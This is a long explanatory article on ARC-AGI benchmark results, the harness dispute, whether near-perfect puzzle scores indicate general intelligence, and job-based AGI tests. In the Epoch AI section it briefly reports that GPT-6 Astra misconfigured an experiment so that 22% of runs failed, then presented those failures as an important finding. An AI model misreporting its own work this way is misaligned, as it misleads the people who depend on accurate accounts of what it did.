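In the invented puzzle from earlier, the output gets its size from a rectangle and its colour from a single cell. The system's first program might copy the rectangle, which gives the right size but the wrong colour on all three example pairs. The system passes these errors to the language model, which writes a second program that takes the colour from the single cell. This program reproduces all three outputs exactly, so the system runs it on the test grid.

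The loop suits these puzzles because every example comes with its correct output, so checking a rule is exact and takes little computation. But a wrong rule can also pass the check, as "use the colour of the lower shape" would here.

Some refinement loops adjust a neural network's parameters instead of a program. Chollet and colleagues report competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters and no earlier training on other data.

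The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% at about $0.20 per task. Commercial systems scored higher but cost far more. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% at $77.16 per task, and the startup Poetiq then built a refinement system that scored 54% at $30.57. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that later in December 2025, Poetiq scored 75% with GPT-5.2 at under $8 per task. That score isn't comparable with the others because it is on the public puzzles.

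Single commercial models soon overtook these systems. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 72.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.74 per task. It scored higher than Deep Think at less than a twentieth of the cost, and it also cost less than the $17 per task that ARC Prize had paid its human testers. Reasoning models can do much of the refining themselves, by trying out a rule, checking it against the examples and revising it before they answer. Developers also had more time to train on similar puzzles, and it's hard to tell from outside how much each factor contributed.

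In 2026, contest entries almost caught up with commercial systems. Entries run on limited hardware without internet access, and teams must publish their code to win a prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private set, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. Chen's score was less than five points below GPT-6.2's, although the two results come from different secret sets. A year earlier, the contest winner had been 30 points behind the best commercial system.

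*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top-ranked systems, which uses a freely available language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics chips. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle separately, each writing and testing programs, and a "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder found that no single component explained the result.

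### ARC-AGI-3 before the summer

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored close to zero, according to R&D World. ARC Prize reported 0.26% in its launch headline, and an April change to the scoring rule may explain the difference. Opus 4.8 raised the record to about 1.5% in the spring. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

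A good score on the older puzzles is a poor predictor of how a model will do on the games. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In the games, a model also has to remember what it has learned over dozens or hundreds of turns, and how well it does that depends partly on the harness.

### The harness dispute

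On 29 July, OpenAI published its explanation for Sol's 7.8% score, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In it, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders write that the low score puzzled them because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They blame two features of ARC Prize's harness.

First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 screens.

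OpenAI changed both settings: it kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and turned on compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex already use both settings. It estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, which is still higher than Sol's score.

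ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, however, accepted general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He said there is "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings, but he could accept that as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost.

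Chollet had good reason to set a limit. The technology blog Noqta describes a harness tuned to particular public games that got Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. A more general harness can also raise scores substantially. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a refinement loop in which models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested it against everything that had happened so far and planned their moves inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with this harness, compared with 13.3% on the same public games with ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Zeng and colleagues reran games with low scores at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, but that can't account for most of the gap.

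OpenAI was right that the old harness lowered its model's score. A person who forgot their plan after every move would also do badly, and none of the human testers had to play like that. But OpenAI's result didn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5, though The Decoder's headline suggests it did. Sol's 38.3% is for the public games, which are easier, and Opus 5's 30.2% is for the semi-private ones. If the settings had also tripled Sol's semi-private score, it would have been about 22%. The Decoder also mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface, without features that Claude's interface already had. If it had, the official scores weren't a fair comparison either.

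### Two conditions, two questions

Since GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize has reported results under two conditions. One is the standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface, so differences in score come from the models rather than the software around them. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to decide what to write in its visible notes, since it can't rely on anything else to carry over. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way.

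The other condition, the Provider Adapter, keeps the games and scoring the same but lets the model use its provider's system for managing memory. For Astra, this means compaction and hidden reasoning that carries over between turns. The condition measures how well a model can play when it runs as its developer intended. Its drawbacks are that the software differs between providers and that ARC Prize can't read the hidden reasoning.

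ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort under both conditions. The costs here are rounded to the nearest $1,000.

| Effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
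| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects the score. The 99.9% score is the best of six runs that all scored at least 96.7%, and the differences between them may be mostly chance. With the standard harness, more reasoning usually raises the score a lot, probably because the model has to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes each turn.

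In the bottom row, the adapter raised Astra's score by more than 60 points even though effort was set to "none", which should have left little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain must therefore have come from something else, most likely compaction.

The adapter runs were also cheaper, but still expensive compared with people. The semi-private set has 55 games, so the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

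Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that the two scores come from different harnesses. ARC Prize's results page makes this mistake easy because it lists both scores in one column without naming the harness. Astra still played much better than Sol on the standard harness, where OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

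The choice of condition can also change which model comes first. In November, with adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%. On the standard harness, Faisal gives 70.3% for Astra and 81.2% for Fable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 79% for Fable, a figure that still puts it ahead of Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained the most of the three from its adapter, rising from 49.8% to 97.5%.

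### Fewer moves than people

In its max-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That baseline leaves out people who failed the level, so Astra was beating the successful players. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected machines to keep using more actions than people even once they could finish the games.

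ARC Prize now describes leading models' performance as close to all-or-nothing. A model that has worked out how a game behaves usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better; otherwise, it gets stuck. This would help explain why scores stayed near zero for months and then rose so quickly.

### Notes and tools

On the standard harness, Astra wrote notes in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game, apparently to keep track of play. In a game with parts that get longer and shorter, for example, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning that it should first lengthen the part with colour 8 and then shorten the one with colour 10. Other notes recorded where the controls were, or which way the player was facing on a given turn. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise.

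ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way through the maze. It then added one for combat, one for predicting where the patrols would go, and one for checking its predictions against what happened on screen. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code or even a scratch pad.

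Contest entrants scored well using the same approach with much smaller models. Frieder's agents try a few moves at a time to test an idea, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that remain available when the model's working memory fills up. They scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics chip. The final winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the private games. That is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, but entrants could design their own harness, so the similar scores don't mean Tufa Labs' model was as good.

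Tufa Labs had also led the contest at mid-year with an agent called The Duck, which turns the game into Python variables and plays by writing and running code. ARC Prize (2026) reports that The Duck, like the harness OpenAI complained about, discards its oldest messages to make room for new ones. The team credits its progress to better base models and to letting the model see the board as a picture as well as text. Hand-built tools made the agent play worse, and it did better when it could improvise its own.

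## Does a near-perfect ARC-AGI score show general intelligence?

A near-perfect score is strong evidence that a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle or small game. It isn't enough to show general intelligence, partly because a system can score well for the wrong reasons and partly because general intelligence includes many abilities these tasks don't test.

### The case for yes

Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss than most benchmark records, because the games were secret, nobody explained the rules, and knowing a lot of facts doesn't help. A model that passes a law exam, by contrast, may have read thousands of past papers. ARC Prize also tried to make the games different from one another. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that its designers checked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the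 games were probably too similar.

ARC Prize writes that Astra "matched and surpassed human parity" in action efficiency. If AGI means learning as efficiently as people do, it seems to follow that Astra is an AGI.

The LessWrong post *arc agi is a genuine agi test but o3 cheated* suggests that older models were bad at learning new tasks from little data, and that this is why they failed at ARC-AGI and couldn't replace most human workers. If so, a model that solves the puzzles has overcome the main obstacle to replacing those workers. The post only says "maybe" about o3, because OpenAI had trained it on some of the benchmark's puzzles. "Cheated" is too harsh, though, since OpenAI used only public training puzzles (75% of them, according to ARC Prize).

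This argument has some historical support. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the reasoning models that caused the jump in ARC-AGI-1 scores also made coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex useful. The puzzles apparently detected something that also mattered outside the benchmark, but one such case is weak evidence that a high score predicts success at other things.

### Familiarity with the format

Models can be familiar with a type of puzzle even when the specific test puzzles are kept secret. Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code without being prompted to, and Chollet and colleagues concluded that models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, meaning that they had adapted to the benchmark in ways that wouldn't help them elsewhere. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers had done this on purpose, or how much it had raised the scores.

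A small experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits that stand for colours in the public evaluation puzzles with arbitrary symbols, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark. The rules stayed the same, but GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

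Beger and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and the drop may have another cause. Language models read text in chunks, and a row of punctuation marks may be harder for them to split up than a row of digits, regardless of their training. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that the gains "may mostly come from massive synthetic-data coverage, not true reasoning". But GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the symbol experiment, so the results fit better with the weaker claim that practice accounts for part of the score.

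The models that now lead on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are newer than GPT-5.2. Their developers have had more time to generate practice puzzles, so the concern applies to them at least as much.

ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of practice harder because its private games were designed to differ from the public ones. A developer could still generate and train on thousands of games with the same grid, the same keys and an unstated goal. ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to discount gains from such training, but outsiders can't see what a company trains on. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra covers how it played but not its training.

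The human players could also draw on their experience of other games, so it is fair for a model to have some familiarity with games. But a model that had practised on a million games very similar to those in the test would have had a much bigger advantage than the human players did.

### What a tiny network can do

Some systems do well on ARC-AGI without being generally intelligent. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. It starts with a rough answer and some working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the process up to 16 times.

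The network outscored several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models could translate, write programs and discuss history, while the network could only solve puzzles. So a system that scores higher on these benchmarks isn't necessarily more general.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a public copy of the network that scored 40%. The network receives a label identifying the puzzle along with each grid. Replacing the labels with a blank or random one reduced its score to zero.

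The network probably learns each puzzle's rule by training on the example pairs and stores that rule under the puzzle's label, so without the right label it can't tell which rule to apply. This doesn't mean that it had memorised the answers. A solver should learn from the examples, but this network needs a round of training for every new puzzle. With a single attempt at each puzzle it scored 29.25%, and the rest of its score came from solving 1,000 altered copies and taking a majority vote.

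The Tiny Recursive Model's ability doesn't seem to generalize far. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles about basic concepts such as "inside and outside". A Tiny Recursive Model they trained on data they had generated averaged 7.4%, compared with 63.5% for the best language model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B.

Other narrow systems have done surprisingly well. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. In December 2024, ARC Prize noted that a large collection of contest programs could together score 81% on the private set. That beat o3's 75.7% at its cheaper setting, though the two scores came from different secret sets of puzzles. A year later, The Decoder argued that such results show how good AI researchers are at meeting almost any abstract target,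 not that AI thinks like a person.

These systems show that a system without general intelligence can get a middling score, and on ARC-AGI-1 even a fairly high one. They are much weaker evidence that Astra's score is misleading. The tiny network scored very low on ARC-AGI-2, and the contest entries that later did well on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 used language models. Astra is also a general-purpose model, so nobody has to infer from the puzzles alone that it can do other things.

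### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also produce the correct grid without finding the rule the puzzle's designer intended. Beger and colleagues tested how often this happens using ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format. ConceptARC has 480 test items, 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "above and below" or "same and different".

The researchers gave the puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for the output grid and a written description of the rule. Team members then sorted the rules by hand into three groups: intended rules, unintended rules that still fit the examples, and rules that don't fit them. They compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study. The table shows the results when the models received the grids as text and could run code.

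| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | 73% | About 7% |

o3 was slightly better than people when judged only by its grids. But for more than a quarter of the grids it got right, it gave a rule other than the intended one.

In one puzzle, for example, the solver had to find the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. The rule happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but failed on the test grid.

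These unintended rules are understandable, because a solver given only digits has no indication that their size is irrelevant, and Beger and colleagues don't call the rules incorrect. The human participants saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have made the same mistake, and nobody has tested what people would do with digits. But a score that partly depends on such rules overstates a model's grasp of the concepts the puzzles are meant to test.

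The comparison has other weaknesses. The team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. If all had been unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would have been about 26%, almost the same as o3's. A model's description may also differ from how it solved the puzzle, although the grid matched the description in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

When the models received pictures instead of text, their scores were too low as a measure of understanding, rather than too high. o3 described the intended rule for 40% of the items but produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly, because it often identified the rule and then failed to draw the grid.

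### Do newer models do the same?

All three models in that study date from 2025, and none ran at its highest effort setting. A follow-up, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It starts from the idea that someone who understands a rule can use it in more than one way. Besides solving each puzzle normally, the models had to do five other things with its rule:

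- write a program that carries it out
- tell valid examples from invalid ones
- make up a new example
- repair a broken example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

On the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude got 84% to 89% of the ordinary grids right, but passed all five of the other tasks on only 38% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new handmade puzzles, none of the five models passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

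These figures look worse than they are. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59% of the time, and most of the models ran at low effort. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the ordinary way, but they didn't measure how well people would do on the five other tasks. Still, the results show that a correct grid is weak evidence that a model can use the rule flexibly.

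Mondorf and colleagues, however, found evidence in models' internal activity that the models do form abstractions that carry over from one puzzle to another. Puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving, removing or recolouring objects, produced similar activity even when their rules and layouts differed. The activity was less similar across puzzles that shared a concept the designers had in mind, such as "inside and outside".

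Their scores also suggest real but patchy understanding. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and the best model got all ten right on just under 24% of the puzzles. If a model solved 63.5% of the grids and its errors were spread at random, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. So the best model must have had a reliable method for some puzzles and an unreliable one, or none, for others.

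These studies all used static puzzles, and they tested open models or models older than Astra. Unintended rules are probably less of a problem in ARC-AGI-3, where each game has at least six levels and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. A player whose rule only happens to fit the first level will probably waste actions later, and Astra wasted very few. Its rules worked, although it may have thought about the games in ways that no person would.

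### What a perfect test of fluid reasoning would leave out

Even if ARC-AGI-3 measured fluid reasoning perfectly, a high score would leave several other abilities untested. The most obvious is knowledge, which the designers excluded on purpose. Someone who is brilliant at working out new games still can't practice medicine without medical knowledge. Language models have plenty of knowledge, so Astra may not lack it, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure it.

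The games also don't test long-term memory, which is a more serious omission. The median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, and players don't need anything they learned in one game to win the next. A model that forgot everything overnight would lose no points, but it would do poorly as an employee or student.

The games also require very little social judgement. Some contain objects that pursue goals, such as guards on patrol, but no player has to notice that a colleague is upset or decide whether a seller is lying. ARC Prize once invited ideas for games that require "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and want. The games don't test physical skill either, since pressing a key takes no dexterity.

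The games are also simpler than the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can often learn what a button does by pressing it once. By contrast, a doctor might have to choose between a treatment that works for 70% of patients and one that works for 50%, without knowing which is which. If the doctor tries each on one patient, the better treatment will come out ahead only 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5). The two will tie 50% of the time, and the worse one will look better 15% of the time. Learning efficiently from such noisy results is a different skill, and the games barely test it.

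Every game also has a winning state, though the player has to discover it. People starting a company or choosing a research question have no preset winning state to find, so they have to decide what would count as success, and they may change their minds halfway.

ARC Prize acknowledges most of this, writing that ARC-AGI-3 "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". But it defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, which would include comforting a friend and laying bricks. The 55 semi-private games are nothing like a random sample of the skills people can learn, so Shieber's argument for generalising from a sample of questions doesn't apply to them.

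### Has ARC Prize moved the goalposts?

ARC Prize has described the link between its benchmarks and AGI in different ways over the years.

| Date | Occasion | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC Prize's post on o3 | "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI" |
| 2025 | Preview page for *ARC-AGI-3* | AGI arrives when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans" |
| April 2026 | ARC Prize's report on human players | "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human" |
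| September 2026 | ARC Prize's post on Astra | Saturating the benchmark isn't "proof of achieving AGI" |

Once Astra matched people on ARC Prize's measure of learning, the foundation said that it had never meant the test as proof of general intelligence and was already thinking about the next one. Someone who read only the middle two rows could reasonably accuse ARC Prize of raising its standard after Astra met it.

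The first row is the best answer to this charge. Chollet wrote in 2024, long before Astra's score was known, that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI". In the same post, he proposed instead that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On that view, each benchmark exists to reveal a remaining gap between people and AI, and a perfect score means only that this gap has closed.

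That reply is mostly sound, since finding a new gap after closing an old one isn't dishonest. But ARC Prize encouraged the misunderstanding with its slogans. It put "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human" at the top of a report about one set of games, which makes it sound as if the games could show whether AGI has been achieved. The September post also says that ARC Prize made the benchmark's limits clear at launch. ARC Prize's launch-day announcement promoted the games as measuring "the frontier of agentic intelligence" and doesn't contain the words "proof of achieving AGI", though ARC Prize may have explained the limits elsewhere.

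Chollet's criterion may be too strict. A machine could match people at nearly everything and still have one blind spot that a designer could turn into a puzzle. Optical illusions exploit similar blind spots in people, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

### Necessary or sufficient?

A near-perfect ARC-AGI score isn't enough to establish AGI under any of the usual definitions. It doesn't show that a system has the knowledge and memory of an educated adult, or that it can do most jobs. Even under ARC Prize's definition, which suits the benchmark best, the score shows efficient learning only in short games with fixed rules, and it doesn't account for any practice the system had beforehand.

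Whether general intelligence requires a high score depends on what counts as high. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. The best models so far score about 80% that way, so none has met that standard yet. But the average human tester scored only 48%, by OpenAI's estimate, so if people count as generally intelligent, a near-perfect score can't be necessary.

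It makes more sense to require only that an AGI not keep failing at games most people can at least partly work out. A system that did, even with a harness that let it remember what it had done, would lack something that people have. The models that scored below 1% in March 2026 may have failed partly because of the harness, so their scores were weaker evidence that AGI hadn't arrived than ARC Prize suggested. Astra has met this modest requirement even with the standard harness, scoring 62.7% on the harder private games. That removes one of the best arguments against calling it an AGI, but calling it one still requires evidence about the abilities the games don't test.

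## Could real jobs or physical tasks serve as the test?

Many jobs require abilities that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test, such as specialist knowledge, memory that lasts for months and a sense of what other people want. Several researchers have therefore proposed real work or everyday physical tasks as the test for AGI. As of late 2026, the best models can do a growing share of this work, but much less reliably than they solve puzzles.

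Real work is appealing as a test mainly because it requires less guessing about what a system can do. When a system scores well on a puzzle, someone still has to argue that it can do other things too. But a company that wants to know whether a machine can answer its customers' calls can let it answer some. The computer scientist Ng (2026) argues in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that a work-based test would also match what the public means by AGI, which is a computer that is as intelligent as a person and can do most or all knowledge work.

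### Five proposals

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005. It measures the share of paid jobs that machines could do acceptably. His lecture slides list jobs such as receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. Nilsson claimed that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most paid tasks. That claim alone doesn't establish that machines able to do most paid tasks would have human-level AI.

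The employment test only works for AGI if the same system has to do all the jobs. A single machine that could do most jobs would be general by almost any definition, but a thousand specialised machines could do the same jobs between them even if none of them could learn a new one. Devices with no intelligence can also replace workers, as push buttons replaced lift operators.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, suggested the robot college student test in 2012, in which a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes like any other student and earn a degree. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this as probably harder than making coffee but easier than the employment test. A degree is good evidence that a human student has spent several years learning, but a language model might already have been trained on the textbooks and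 graduate without learning anything new. Testers could guard against this by comparing its answers before and after each course, or by teaching it material newer than its training data.

The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. As MIRI recounts, he predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in a stranger's home. To pass, a robot has to find the coffee and a cup, figure out how to use the machine and clear away whatever is in front of it. Passing would show that it can see, handle objects and use everyday knowledge in a new place. But a company could train a robot in thousands of kitchens until it could make coffee in nearly any house, even if it could do nothing else.

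In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. He intended the test to detect "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI. Success would ideally require market research, product design, negotiation and a plan that works with real suppliers.

It could also come from luck. A gambler who starts with $100,000 and plays at fair odds until reaching $1 million or going broke succeeds one time in ten. If 20 companies each entered a system that did nothing cleverer than this, the chance of at least one pass would be

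$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

An online shop that stakes everything on one fashionable product depends heavily on luck, so a single attempt is weak evidence whether it succeeds or fails. The same is true of informal trials. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions one in which the management professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business.

Ng's Turing-AGI test, from January 2026, is the best designed of the five. A judge designs a work experience lasting several days, and the test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, carries it out on a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. The subject might first train as a call centre operator, then take calls and get feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled professional.

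The developer doesn't know the job in advance and so can't prepare the machine for it, and the training period tests whether the machine learns. But McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, objects that no single task can reveal general intelligence, because general intelligence means coping with tasks nobody foresaw.

Repeating the test with different jobs would mostly answer this. A machine that can do half of all remote jobs has a 50% chance of passing on one job chosen at random, about a 3% chance of passing on all of five and about a 0.1% chance of passing on all of ten. Ten jobs would be enough to expose a machine with gaps that large, provided that the judges choose at random and don't all pick similar jobs, such as call-centre work.

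### One employer's results

Nobody has reported a full Turing-AGI test, but the research group Epoch AI has done something similar with its own staff's work. The effort began in February 2026, when one of its researchers tried to automate his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that the models failed every task he gave them.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger round in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of new studies. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

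Epoch graded the work against the requirements it sets for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They don't take this to mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job. The requirements the models met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

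Some of the mistakes would worry an employer. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying such a small token budget (a limit on how much text they could process) that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with far too much on it.

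In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements and Fable 5.2 met 82%, but none of the six models reached Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so telling them to recheck their output might not have helped much.

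Epoch drops tasks once they can be done by AI, so "none on any task" makes models look less capable than they are. For example, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step. ARC Prize also filters its tasks, keeping only games that people can finish. The November result shows that some of Epoch's work is still beyond every model. Epoch is also a single employer, and its staff can ask a colleague a question or fix a draft before anyone grades it.

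A newer test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour working days in which an AI agent's duties change and it must follow the organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

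The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the AI's finished work with the freelancer's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

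When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Newer models, such as Fable 5.2, would probably do better.

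In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The human level is somewhat below a perfect score, since a second freelancer wouldn't match the first one every time, but professionals would presumably do far better than 16%.

Models do much better on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from 2025, discussed on the podcast Justified Posteriors, Claude Opus won or tied 47.6% of comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9%.

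A model matched or beat professionals in most GDPval comparisons, while a newer model did so on fewer than one in six of the other benchmark's freelance projects. This is partly because GDPval's tasks are shorter and come with clear instructions, and many result in a document or spreadsheet. The freelance projects often require the model to use 3D or video software for hours. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* also points out that GDPval measures tasks, not jobs. A professor teaches, does research, supports students and fills out annual reports, so a machine that can write the reports can do only part of the job.

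GDPval chooses fields by their share of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think this is a mistake. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That is sensible for tracking where expensive models are worth their price, but a test of AGI needs breadth, so GDPval's way of choosing fields suits it better.

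### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can get before a model becomes unreliable. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people took one hour and four hours, for example, the task counts as two hours long. Each model gets six attempts. METR then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

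$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

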